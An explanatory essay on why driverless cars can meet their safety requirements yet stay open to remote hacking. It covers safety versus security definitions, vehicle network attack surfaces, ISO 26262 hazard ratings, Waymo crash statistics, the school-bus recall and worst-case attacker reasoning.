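# Self-driving cars that are safe in normal use but open to remote hacking

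## What does it mean for a self-driving car to be safe but not secure?

A self-driving car's computers steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. Engineers judge the car's safety and security separately. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by unintended faults, errors or difficult conditions, such as a dead sensor or a storm that hides a pedestrian. Security is resistance to people who try to misuse, disable or take over the system.

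*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses self-driving cars to distinguish safety from security. An autonomous vehicle may be "safe under normal conditions yet remain insecure", because someone could hack it remotely. Such a car might drive for years with fewer crashes than human drivers have, and that record would be accurate even though the car had been open to attack the whole time.

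The three computer scientists distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as not causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when the inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. An attack can damage the system's confidentiality (outsiders read what they should not), integrity (outsiders change something) or availability (outsiders stop it working). In a driverless taxi, the log of where riders went needs confidentiality, the command to brake needs integrity, and the company's link to its cars needs availability.

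Lin and colleagues also break a security problem down into an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset might be control of the brakes, and the vulnerability might be software that accepts commands without checking where they came from. Without an adversary, the vulnerability hurts nobody, so a car can have a serious weakness for years without it causing a crash.

### A checksum and a secret key

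Lin and colleagues use a problem from computer networking to explain why safety and security need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message, and Bob wants to know whether it arrived unchanged.

Suppose the message is a speed limit, 25. Alice adds the digits, 2 + 5 = 7, and sends "25, 7". The extra number is a checksum. Noise on the line turns the 2 into an 8, so Bob receives "85, 7". He adds 8 + 5, gets 13, sees that 13 is not 7, and throws the message away. (Real checksums use better arithmetic than this, since two errors that cancel out would slip past a simple sum.)

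Now suppose Eve is on the line and wants Bob to believe that the limit is 85. She changes the same digit in the same way, but she also knows how checksums work, so she adds the digits herself and sends "85, 13". Bob's sum matches, so he accepts the message.

The remedy is a message authentication code, a check number computed from both the message and a secret. Suppose Alice and Bob have privately agreed on two random numbers between 0 and 100, 17 and 58. Alice multiplies the message by 17, adds 58, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. For the message 25, she gets 425 + 58 = 483, which leaves a remainder of 79, so she sends "25, 79". If noise turns the message into 85, Bob gets 1445 + 58 = 1503, which leaves a remainder of 89. This does not match 79, so he rejects the message, as he did with the checksum.

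Eve is now stuck as well, because she cannot compute the number she needs, 89. She has seen 25 together with 79, but that fits 101 different pairs of secret numbers, and each pair gives a different code for 85. She can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. This toy version protects only one message, because Eve could work out the secret from two messages that use it. Real codes are far longer, and Alice and Bob can keep using the same key.

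The keyed code catches both the noise and Eve's tampering, but security doesn't include safety. If Alice misread the road sign and sent 85 by mistake, the code would still confirm that the message came from Alice and that nobody had changed it, and Bob would have the wrong number.

### From a phone to a car door

The same gap runs through the wiring of an ordinary modern car. The easiest way to see the parts is to follow one command.

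A rider taps "unlock" in an app. The phone sends the request over the internet to the backend, the company's servers, which check that the account is allowed to use the car. The backend then sends a command over the mobile network to the telematics unit, the part of the car with its own mobile connection. The telematics unit puts a short message on the CAN bus, the wiring shared by the car's control units, which are small computers that each handle one job, such as brakes, steering or locks. The door's control unit reads the message and runs the lock motor.

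*Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) cited an estimate that a luxury car had up to 70 control units running tens of millions of lines of code. The number of units has since grown to around 100. Every message on the CAN bus carries a checksum to catch errors caused by electrical noise, but the original design has no shared secret, like Alice and Bob's, to authenticate the sender. The door's control unit therefore can't tell whether an unlock message came from the telematics unit or another device on the same wire.

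Manufacturers often connect the media system to the CAN bus so that the speakers can play warning chimes or so that mechanics can update all the control units the same way. As Checkoway and colleagues point out, an attacker who corrupts even the CD player can then use it to reach everything else on the bus. A common defence is to split the wiring into several networks and place a gateway between them that lets through only the messages needed on the other side.

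Suppose the backend accepts a stranger's request as the rider's. The telematics unit, the bus and the lock then all work as designed, and the door opens for the stranger. An engineer checking the car for broken parts would find none.

A driverless car has all of these parts plus an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the car. This system takes in data from cameras and other sensors and sends steering and braking requests to the control units. The car also depends more on its network link, which carries over-the-air software updates and remote assistance. In remote assistance, a distant person answers queries from the car or suggests a path, while the car keeps control of the driving.

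### Driver assistance, automated driving and "remote"

People often call cars "self-driving" when they still need a driver. The usual scale of driving automation comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE, an engineering standards body. The scale has six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5, and sorts features by the roles of the human and the machine.

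The important difference is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human must "remain fully engaged in the driving task at all times", according to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving for a sustained period within an operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they are designed for. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system signals. A driverless taxi is Level 4, which means it brings itself to a minimal-risk stop if it cannot continue.

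An SAE level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another. The scale defines roles by what the designers intended, even if people act differently. SAE still considers someone who stops watching the road under cruise control to be the driver, though a negligent one. NHTSA reports that companies have sometimes misfiled crashes of Level 2 systems as crashes of automated driving systems, and vice versa.

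Someone can hack a car that doesn't drive itself. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation because it steps in only for a moment, but it requires a computer that can apply the brakes without the driver's foot, which is all an attacker needs. The work that Lin and colleagues cite for their self-driving example is a set of 2010 experiments on an ordinary production car, in which the researchers had a direct connection to the internal network. The experiments support the claim that software can take control of the brakes away from a driver, but they don't by themselves support the claim that an attacker can do this remotely.

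The evidence for "remote" came a year later from Checkoway and colleagues, who mapped the car's attack surface, all the points at which an attacker can try to get data or commands in. They sorted these points by how close the attacker must come:

- With indirect physical access, the attacker never touches the car but gets something into it through another person, such as a doctored CD or a mechanic's infected laptop.
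- With short-range wireless access, the attacker places a transmitter near the car, between 5 and 300 metres away depending on the channel. Bluetooth and wireless keys belong here.
- With long-range wireless access, the attacker can be more than a kilometre away. Some of these channels are broadcasts that any car in the area can pick up, such as digital radio. Others, above all the mobile link of the telematics unit, go to one particular car.

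The mobile link is the most useful of these to an attacker because it works from any distance, carries data in both directions and is largely anonymous.

Checkoway and colleagues use "remote" broadly enough to include the doctored CD. From here on, a remote attack means one made through a network by someone who is neither touching the car nor near it. This includes an attacker on another continent who has broken into the backend, but not someone in the next lane with a Bluetooth transmitter or someone who sticks tape over a stop sign.

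### Four kinds of car

Since a car can have either property without the other, there are four possibilities.

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A driverless taxi drives well throughout its operating domain, and its control units reject any command that lacks a valid keyed code. | The taxi drives just as well, but its telematics unit carries out commands from anyone who reaches it over the mobile network. |
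| **Unsafe** | The taxi rejects every forged command, but its cameras miss pedestrians in a sudden downpour. | A prototype misses the same pedestrians, and its makers left a test login open to the internet. |

A passenger could ride in both taxis in the top row every day and notice no difference. Repairing one fault would not help with another, so stronger keys will not make the cameras work in the rain. Lin and colleagues state this as a general principle, "Neither dimension can compensate for deficiencies in the other", and compare a structurally sound building that burglars can enter with a fortified one that has faulty wiring.

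The table makes the categories look more absolute than they are. A car is safe only under certain operating conditions and secure only against certain attackers, so calling it safe or secure means little without specifying them. A taxi that is safe in Phoenix may be unsafe in snow. Checkoway and colleagues considered an attacker who can get a car of the same model and has the skill to take its systems apart, but cannot guess long secret keys. A car that resists this attacker might still be vulnerable to a dishonest employee with a password.

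Security also covers more than harm on the road. In their experiments, Checkoway and colleagues could track a car's position, listen to conversations in the cabin and prepare a theft. None of these need cause a crash, so a safety engineer who counts only injuries would not record them.

### The dispute over the words

Not everyone would call the hackable taxi safe. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes definitions of safety and security as "often inconsistent" across research communities. Some researchers treat security as part of safety, some do the reverse, and others keep the two separate.

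Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what engineers are protecting. Safety work protects the outside world from the system, while security work protects the system from outsiders. This usually gives the same answer as sorting by intent, but the two can differ when an attacker takes over a car and drives it into a wall. For Qi and colleagues, the takeover is a security failure and the crash is the kind of harm that safety work is meant to prevent. Lin and colleagues also call such a crash a safety failure, although by their own definition it can't be one, because somebody intended it. Sorting by intent is also hard because people sometimes feed machines strange inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and it can be unclear whether that counts as an attack. A teenager who waves a stop sign at a driverless taxi to see what happens may not be an adversary, but the taxi's computers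 receive the same image as they would from an attacker.

The distinction between safety and security has had practical effects. US makers of medical devices already worked under rules that required them to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue separate guidance to make sure that they considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues similarly worry that AI researchers will call for "safety" rules, assuming these include security, and that officials used to the narrow sense of the word will write rules that leave it out. Translation makes this worse, because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). This mattered in talks on nuclear weapons, where the United States could share safety methods more freely than security methods, which might reveal its own weak points.

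The wide sense has influential supporters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". They define security separately, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. Lin and colleagues objected to this breadth in the 2025 edition, but the new edition keeps it. The report covers general-purpose AI, not cars, but under its definition the hackable taxi's safety would depend partly on how likely someone is to attack it, and could change overnight without any change to the car.

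An older argument for the wide sense comes from engineering. Engineers who follow Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, define safety as freedom from losses, whatever the cause, including losses someone causes deliberately. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) treats Young and Leveson's work as the foundation for analysing safety and security together. Young and Leveson extended STPA, a method of hazard analysis (listing what could go wrong by fault or error), to cover attacks and called the new version STPA-Sec.

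Applied to a car, the method starts from a loss, such as a passenger dying in a crash. The analyst then looks for states of the car that could lead to that loss, such as not slowing down when it must, and for the control problem behind each state, such as a brake command that never takes effect. The analyst looks for causes last, and lists attacks, such as someone blocking the command, alongside accidental causes such as a wet connector or a software bug. One remedy often addresses several causes. For example, making the car stop by itself whenever commands cease to arrive addresses both the wet connector and the blocked command. Investigators may never learn whether anyone intended a loss, which is another reason to design against the loss and worry less about the motive.

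I think this argument is strong on how to analyse a car but weaker on whether the cause matters. Stopping the car when no commands arrive does nothing against a forged command that arrives on time and looks correct, just as Alice's checksum did nothing against Eve. Leveson's followers can fairly answer that the analyst also looks for forged messages in the last step of their method. But then the analyst has to consider an intelligent opponent, and will require a secret key where a checksum would have been enough against noise alone.

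A joint analysis can also catch conflicts between safety and security that two separate teams might miss. For example, a car's doors should unlock after a crash so that rescuers can get in, but a thief might try to forge the message that unlocks them. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* mentions a method derived from STPA that automatically searches for conflicts between safety and security measures.

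The narrow sense is more useful for driverless cars, because the wide sense leaves no short way to describe a car that drives very well but that a stranger could take over. From here on, a car "meets its safety requirements" if it meets the requirements that engineers wrote for unintended failure, meaning faults, errors and hard conditions within its operating domain. Harm that begins with a deliberate attack counts as a security failure, even when it ends in a crash. This usage can mislead people, because a company could truthfully announce that its cars meet every safety requirement, and most of the public would take that to include protection against hackers.

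## How is a driverless car shown to be safe?

To show that a driverless car is safe, companies rely on engineering analysis of its design, tests in simulation and on closed tracks, and its crash record on public roads. The crash record is the most convincing evidence, but collecting it takes years of driving among the public. Companies therefore need the analysis and tests to justify removing the driver before that record exists.

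### Hazard analysis

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers harm from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. Engineers who follow it begin with a hazard analysis and rate every hazard on three scales. Suppose a fault makes a car brake fully at 65 mph with a truck close behind:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are likely to kill). A truck hitting the car at that speed could kill the passengers, so this is S3.
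- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. If the car spends more than a tenth of its operating time in fast traffic with someone close behind, this is E4.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. At C2, at least 90% of drivers could. At C3, fewer could.

The standard uses a lookup table to turn these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C, and 10 means D, the strictest. In a car with a driver, who might override the brakes by pressing the accelerator, the engineers could choose C2, which makes 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, or ASIL C. Without a driver, they would choose C3 for the same fault, which raises the total to 10, or ASIL D.

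The ratings are judgements, and small changes in them matter. A team that thinks trucks rarely follow so closely could choose an exposure rating of E3, which would lower the required safety level by one without any change to the car. The scales also don't account for someone deliberately trying to make the car brake.

The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard without a valid request". For ASIL D, random hardware faults should violate that goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. For a fleet of 3,000 cars that each run 20 hours a day, that limit is about one violation every four and a half years.

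Nobody can test a new design for 100 million hours before launch, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose one processor wrongly commands hard braking in one hour out of 100,000. If the brakes act only when a second processor gives the same command, and the second errs just as rarely and independently, both will err in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is well inside the target. But if both processors share a power supply, and a voltage dip upsets them both once in 10 million hours, the result is ten times worse than the target, however good the processors are. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent parts at once. The second processor also creates a new hazard that the team has to rate, because either processor can now block braking that the car needs.

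### Failures without a fault

A car can brake unnecessarily even when every part works. For example, its radar may pick up a strong echo from a metal sign above the road, and its software may mistake the echo for a stopped vehicle and brake as programmed. Because nothing malfunctioned, this falls under ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", rather than ISO 26262.

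Here the engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances like the overhead sign that expose a weakness in the sensors, the software or the specification. They sort the situations a car could meet by whether the car handles them safely and whether the team knows about them. If a situation is known to be unsafe, they can change the design or narrow the operating domain so that the car never meets it. Unknown unsafe situations are harder because nobody can list them, so the team can only keep searching until new ones turn up rarely enough to meet a target it set beforehand.

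### The safety case

Somebody then has to decide whether all this work shows that the car is safe enough to operate without a human driver. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products, covers how to argue for that decision. The company writes a safety case, a structured argument in which a broad claim (the car is acceptably safe in its operating domain) rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence. The claim that the car does not brake without cause might rest on the processor arithmetic, tests with overhead signs, and a measure the company tracks after launch, such as unexplained hard stops per thousand miles. If that rate rises above the level assumed in the safety case, the claim is no longer fully supported, even if nobody has been hurt.

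UL 4600 lists many topics that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessor to review the result. It does not prescribe particular tests or set a crash rate to beat. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, aims for an "absence of unreasonable risk" and checks each new software version against its own acceptance criteria. It publishes crash statistics to check that process afterwards, and says they are not meant to define what is safe enough.

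### Simulation and test tracks

A simulator can put a car through dangerous situations thousands of times without hurting anyone. Crashes are rare, though, so a car in realistic simulated traffic drives for a very long time between them. If testers stage only dangerous scenes instead, they don't learn how often the car would crash in real traffic.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulator that tries to get around this. It starts with a model of ordinary traffic based on recordings of real driving, and adds "adversities", each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, when a simulated driver comes within 20 metres of a car that is moving at least 5 metres per second slower, there is a small chance that the driver runs into it. The researchers calibrate these probabilities so that the overall accident rate matches real statistics. A learning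 algorithm then makes the adversities more common at the moments when they would test the car most. To recover the true crash rate, the simulator gives less weight to the resulting crashes. If a cut-in is 1,000 times more likely than in real traffic, a crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. Sun and colleagues say that this makes the estimate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The researchers tried the method on Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. Over about 6,000 runs, its planning software had 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 240 miles, compared with 1.86 per million miles for the average human driver. The result doesn't apply to commercial driverless taxis, which run different software. Autoware's crash rate would probably be higher with real sensors, because the researchers gave the planner perfect information about everything around it, so its crashes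 came only from bad decisions.

In a fuller simulation, with Autoware driving a virtual car, another vehicle cut in sharply and the test car braked to a complete stop. It then pulled away so hesitantly that the car behind ran into it. The test car would have passed a test that scripted only the cut-in and ended once the car had stopped.

Waymo has also rerun real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. This is not very surprising, since a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will start few fatal crashes. The software avoided 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver and had to react to someone else's mistake.

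All of these results depend on how well the simulated drivers and sensors match real ones. Engineers can use a test track to help check this. For example, they can pull a dummy pedestrian out from behind a parked van, measure how a real car and its sensors respond, and compare the result with the simulator's prediction. Sun and colleagues linked their simulator to a virtual copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, for this sort of work. However, cars can't cover many miles on a track, and they meet only situations that someone thought to set up.

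### The road record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also estimates 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. In the most serious category, Waymo's cars had 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's June 2026 update, which covered 220 million miles up to March, showed similar reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%.

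Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis drive, leaving out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so it weights each district by how much Waymo's cars drive there. Drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to NHTSA, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to make up for this. The resulting human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

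A crash rate also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record is a count of its own vehicles that crashed, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. For the United States in 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The human figure that Sun and colleagues used, 1.86, looks like a count of crashes. If so, Autoware was about 1,300 times worse than human drivers, not 2,000 times as they reported.

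Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Their most recent paper, Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This is still true in the newer data, in which Waymo's cars had 15 such injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. These include crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, as happened to the hesitant car in the simulator.

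Quartz reported the complaint that much of the evidence comes from Waymo itself or its partners. Peer review does not answer this complaint, but a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, partly does. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) allowed for unreported human crashes by reducing the Waymo count rather than raising the human one. They read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Of 736 crashes involving all companies' automated cars, 159 met or might have met this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver.

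| | Waymo, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50.0 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Any that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Waymo, per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

The two results are closer than they look in the bottom row. When Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes with injuries, they found 81% fewer. In Austin, the exception to their main result, Waymo's crash rate was 3% to 4% above the human rate. That figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and with one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate.

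The IIHS study is only partly independent, because the mileage still comes from Waymo. No other company publishes enough data for the same calculation. The human drivers also used faster roads, which may explain part of the difference in crash rates. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human drivers' crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also notes that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41% against 27%). This may only be because taxis drive more at night, but nobody has the mileage by hour needed to check.

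Critics also object to using the average human driver as a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average does not by itself make a car safe. The comparison does show how the number of crashes changes when these taxis replace typical driving. The average also includes old cars without modern safety features. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, compared Waymo's taxis with recent models only and still found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury.

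Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries. Nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of this gap. This finding is about the severity of crashes, so it doesn't change the evidence that driverless cars have fewer of them. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. That is a good reply for crashes in general, but some of the fall in injuries must still come from cars being empty.

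### How many miles are enough?

Traffic deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles of driving may not be enough to show whether a driverless fleet causes fewer of them than human drivers do. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, calculates how many miles would be enough.

Suppose a car has a fatal crash at a rate of r per mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without one is 1 − r, and its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs so many clean miles that a car with rate r would get through them only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

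miles = −ln(0.05) / rate ≈ 3.0 / rate

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

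Waymo's total is almost exactly 275 million miles, but under the formula that distance is enough only if the record includes no fatal crashes. After one fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and after two, to about 578 million. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The human rate also depends on which roads are counted. In the figures of Teoh and colleagues, which leave out freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. That is about twice the rate Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash separately. At this rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough, and human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo has counted three crashes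 with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, leaving aside any whose police reports it has not been able to get. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, but does not establish it.

Injuries don't present this difficulty, because Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over a thousand. This is strong evidence that its taxis have hurt fewer people than average drivers would have on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas with little snow. The comparison excludes freeways, and it isn't evidence about other companies' cars or about driving in a Minneapolis winter.

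The total also mixes many versions of the software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that human drivers as a group change slowly, whereas each software release can change a whole fleet's risk at once. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, Jang estimated that an insurer setting a price in one city should give that city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46% and the pooled record the rest. There is even less data on a single release in a single city, so a new version could drive worse in some respect for months before the change appeared in the totals.

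### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

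The Austin school district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year. In one, the student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that a software update would fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

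Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The fault began with the software release of 20 August and, as far as Waymo knew, ended with the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.

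The cars mishandled stopped school buses, a situation that driving instructors cover, even though no part had broken and nobody had attacked them. ISO 21448 is meant to catch this kind of failure. Crash statistics could not have revealed it, because they don't count a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The rate of traffic violations per thousand stopped buses might have revealed it, if someone had been tracking that rate for each software release. Instead, the public evidence came from a television station and a school district.

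The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into further incidents with Austin school buses, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

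Waymo had two other recalls in 2026 for failures that involved no attacker, and both times it restricted the conditions in which its cars could drive while it worked on the software. According to NHTSA, it tightened the limits on driving in bad weather after cars drove into standing water. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed.

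## Why does a good safety record say so little about hacking?

A fleet's crash record covers only the situations its cars happened to encounter. A hacker who can send data to a car can create situations that ordinary traffic almost never produces, and can choose the ones the car handles worst. A low crash rate is therefore strong evidence that the cars are safe in ordinary driving, but weak evidence that they are safe from attacks.

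### Average harm and chosen harm

Suppose that a car meets situation 1 with probability p₁ per mile, and that each meeting causes h₁ serious crashes on average. Situation 2 has p₂ and h₂, and so on. The safety risk is an average over everything the car might meet:

safety risk per mile = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

An attacker picks one situation and makes it happen, so its natural probability no longer matters:

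harm open to an attacker = the largest h among the situations they can create

Qi and colleagues find the same contrast in machine learning. Engineers who worry about accidents minimise the average loss, while those who worry about attacks minimise the worst loss an opponent can inflict, regardless of how likely an attack is.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Situation | Times per million miles | Chance of a serious crash each time | Serious crashes per million miles |
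|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver cuts in sharply | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Low sun dazzles the cameras | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
| One particular garbled message reaches the brakes | 0.000001 | 1 in 2 | 0.0000005 |

The message accounts for only about one serious crash in 30,000, so a safety engineer should work on the cut-ins first and could reasonably leave the message until last. But an attacker who can send the message would try it first, because it works half the time.

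The message in the table turns up once in a trillion miles. That is about the right figure for a specific string of five bytes, which has 1.1 trillion possible values, if electrical noise produces one random string per mile. Over the 271 million rider-only miles that Waymo has driven, the expected number of appearances is:

271,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00027

Waymo would have to repeat its whole driving record about 3,700 times before it could expect to see the message once, but an attacker who knows the message and can reach the right wire can send it at any time.

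Some situations never arise in honest use. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham describe a British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframe was busy overnight. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine compared it with the PIN the customer typed. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and took the other person's money. On an honest card, the number and the PIN always belong to the same customer, so the bank could have handled any number of honest withdrawals without learning of the flaw.

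Anderson and Needham use the name "Murphy's computer" for a machine that suffers random faults. Security engineers have to program "Satan's computer", which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

The harm from an attack on a car depends heavily on its timing. Guidance from the University of York gives the example of false data that triggers a vehicle's emergency brake in the middle of a junction. Under ISO 26262, if a car spends less than 1% of its time in the middle of junctions, this hazard has an exposure rating of only E2. With the worst ratings for severity and controllability, the total is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, or ASIL B. But an attacker can wait until the car is in the junction, which makes the low exposure rating meaningless. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) describes attack software that, in simulation, used a small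 neural network to pick the moment when interference was most likely to cause a collision.

In all these examples, the car's own software is still driving, and the attacker feeds it bad inputs. An attacker who can send commands straight to the steering and brakes bypasses that software. The 271 million miles are evidence of how safely the software drives, but it is no longer controlling the car.

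### Two channels with one flaw

Engineers often protect a car against faults by duplicating parts. Suppose a car has two braking channels, and each fails in one hour out of 10,000. The chance that both fail in the same hour is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has)

If the failures are independent, this is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or once in 100 million hours. But if both channels run the same software, an attacker who finds a message that crashes it can send that message to both, which raises the last term in the formula from 1/10,000 to 1. The second channel, which made the brakes 10,000 times more reliable against random faults, then gives no protection against this attacker.

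This is a common-cause failure, like the voltage dip that upset two processors with a shared power supply. Unlike a voltage dip, which happens by chance, an attacker looks for whatever the channels have in common. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) warn in *Security-Informed Safety* that security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers. Engineers assume that independence when they multiply the two probabilities.

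Having two teams write different software for the two channels helps less than one might hope. Bellovin (2016), a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes in his lecture slides that bugs in separately written programs are correlated. Sometimes the specification that both teams used is wrong (he gives estimates of 25% to 50%), and sometimes different programmers misunderstand the same thing in the same way.

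Even if the two programs have entirely different flaws, the second channel helps less against an attacker than against accidental failures. If an expert needs 500 hours to find each flaw, finding both takes 1,000 hours, so the extra channel doubles the attacker's work, whereas it cut accidental failures by a factor of 10,000. The attacker also doesn't need to find both flaws in the same hour, since they can keep the first until they find the second.

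Two channels can share things that don't appear on a wiring diagram, such as the server that sends their updates. They may also share an operating system, which is meant to keep programs from interfering with one another. According to *no safety without cyber security* (2020), that operating system needs to be as trustworthy as the most critical program it protects, because an attacker who takes it over can bypass all the barriers between programs.

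### Why quiet years don't give a rate

If nobody has crashed a company's cars by hacking them in five years, that is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A clean record is better evidence about ordinary crashes because they happen at a fairly steady rate, so each mile without one is a little more evidence that the rate is low.

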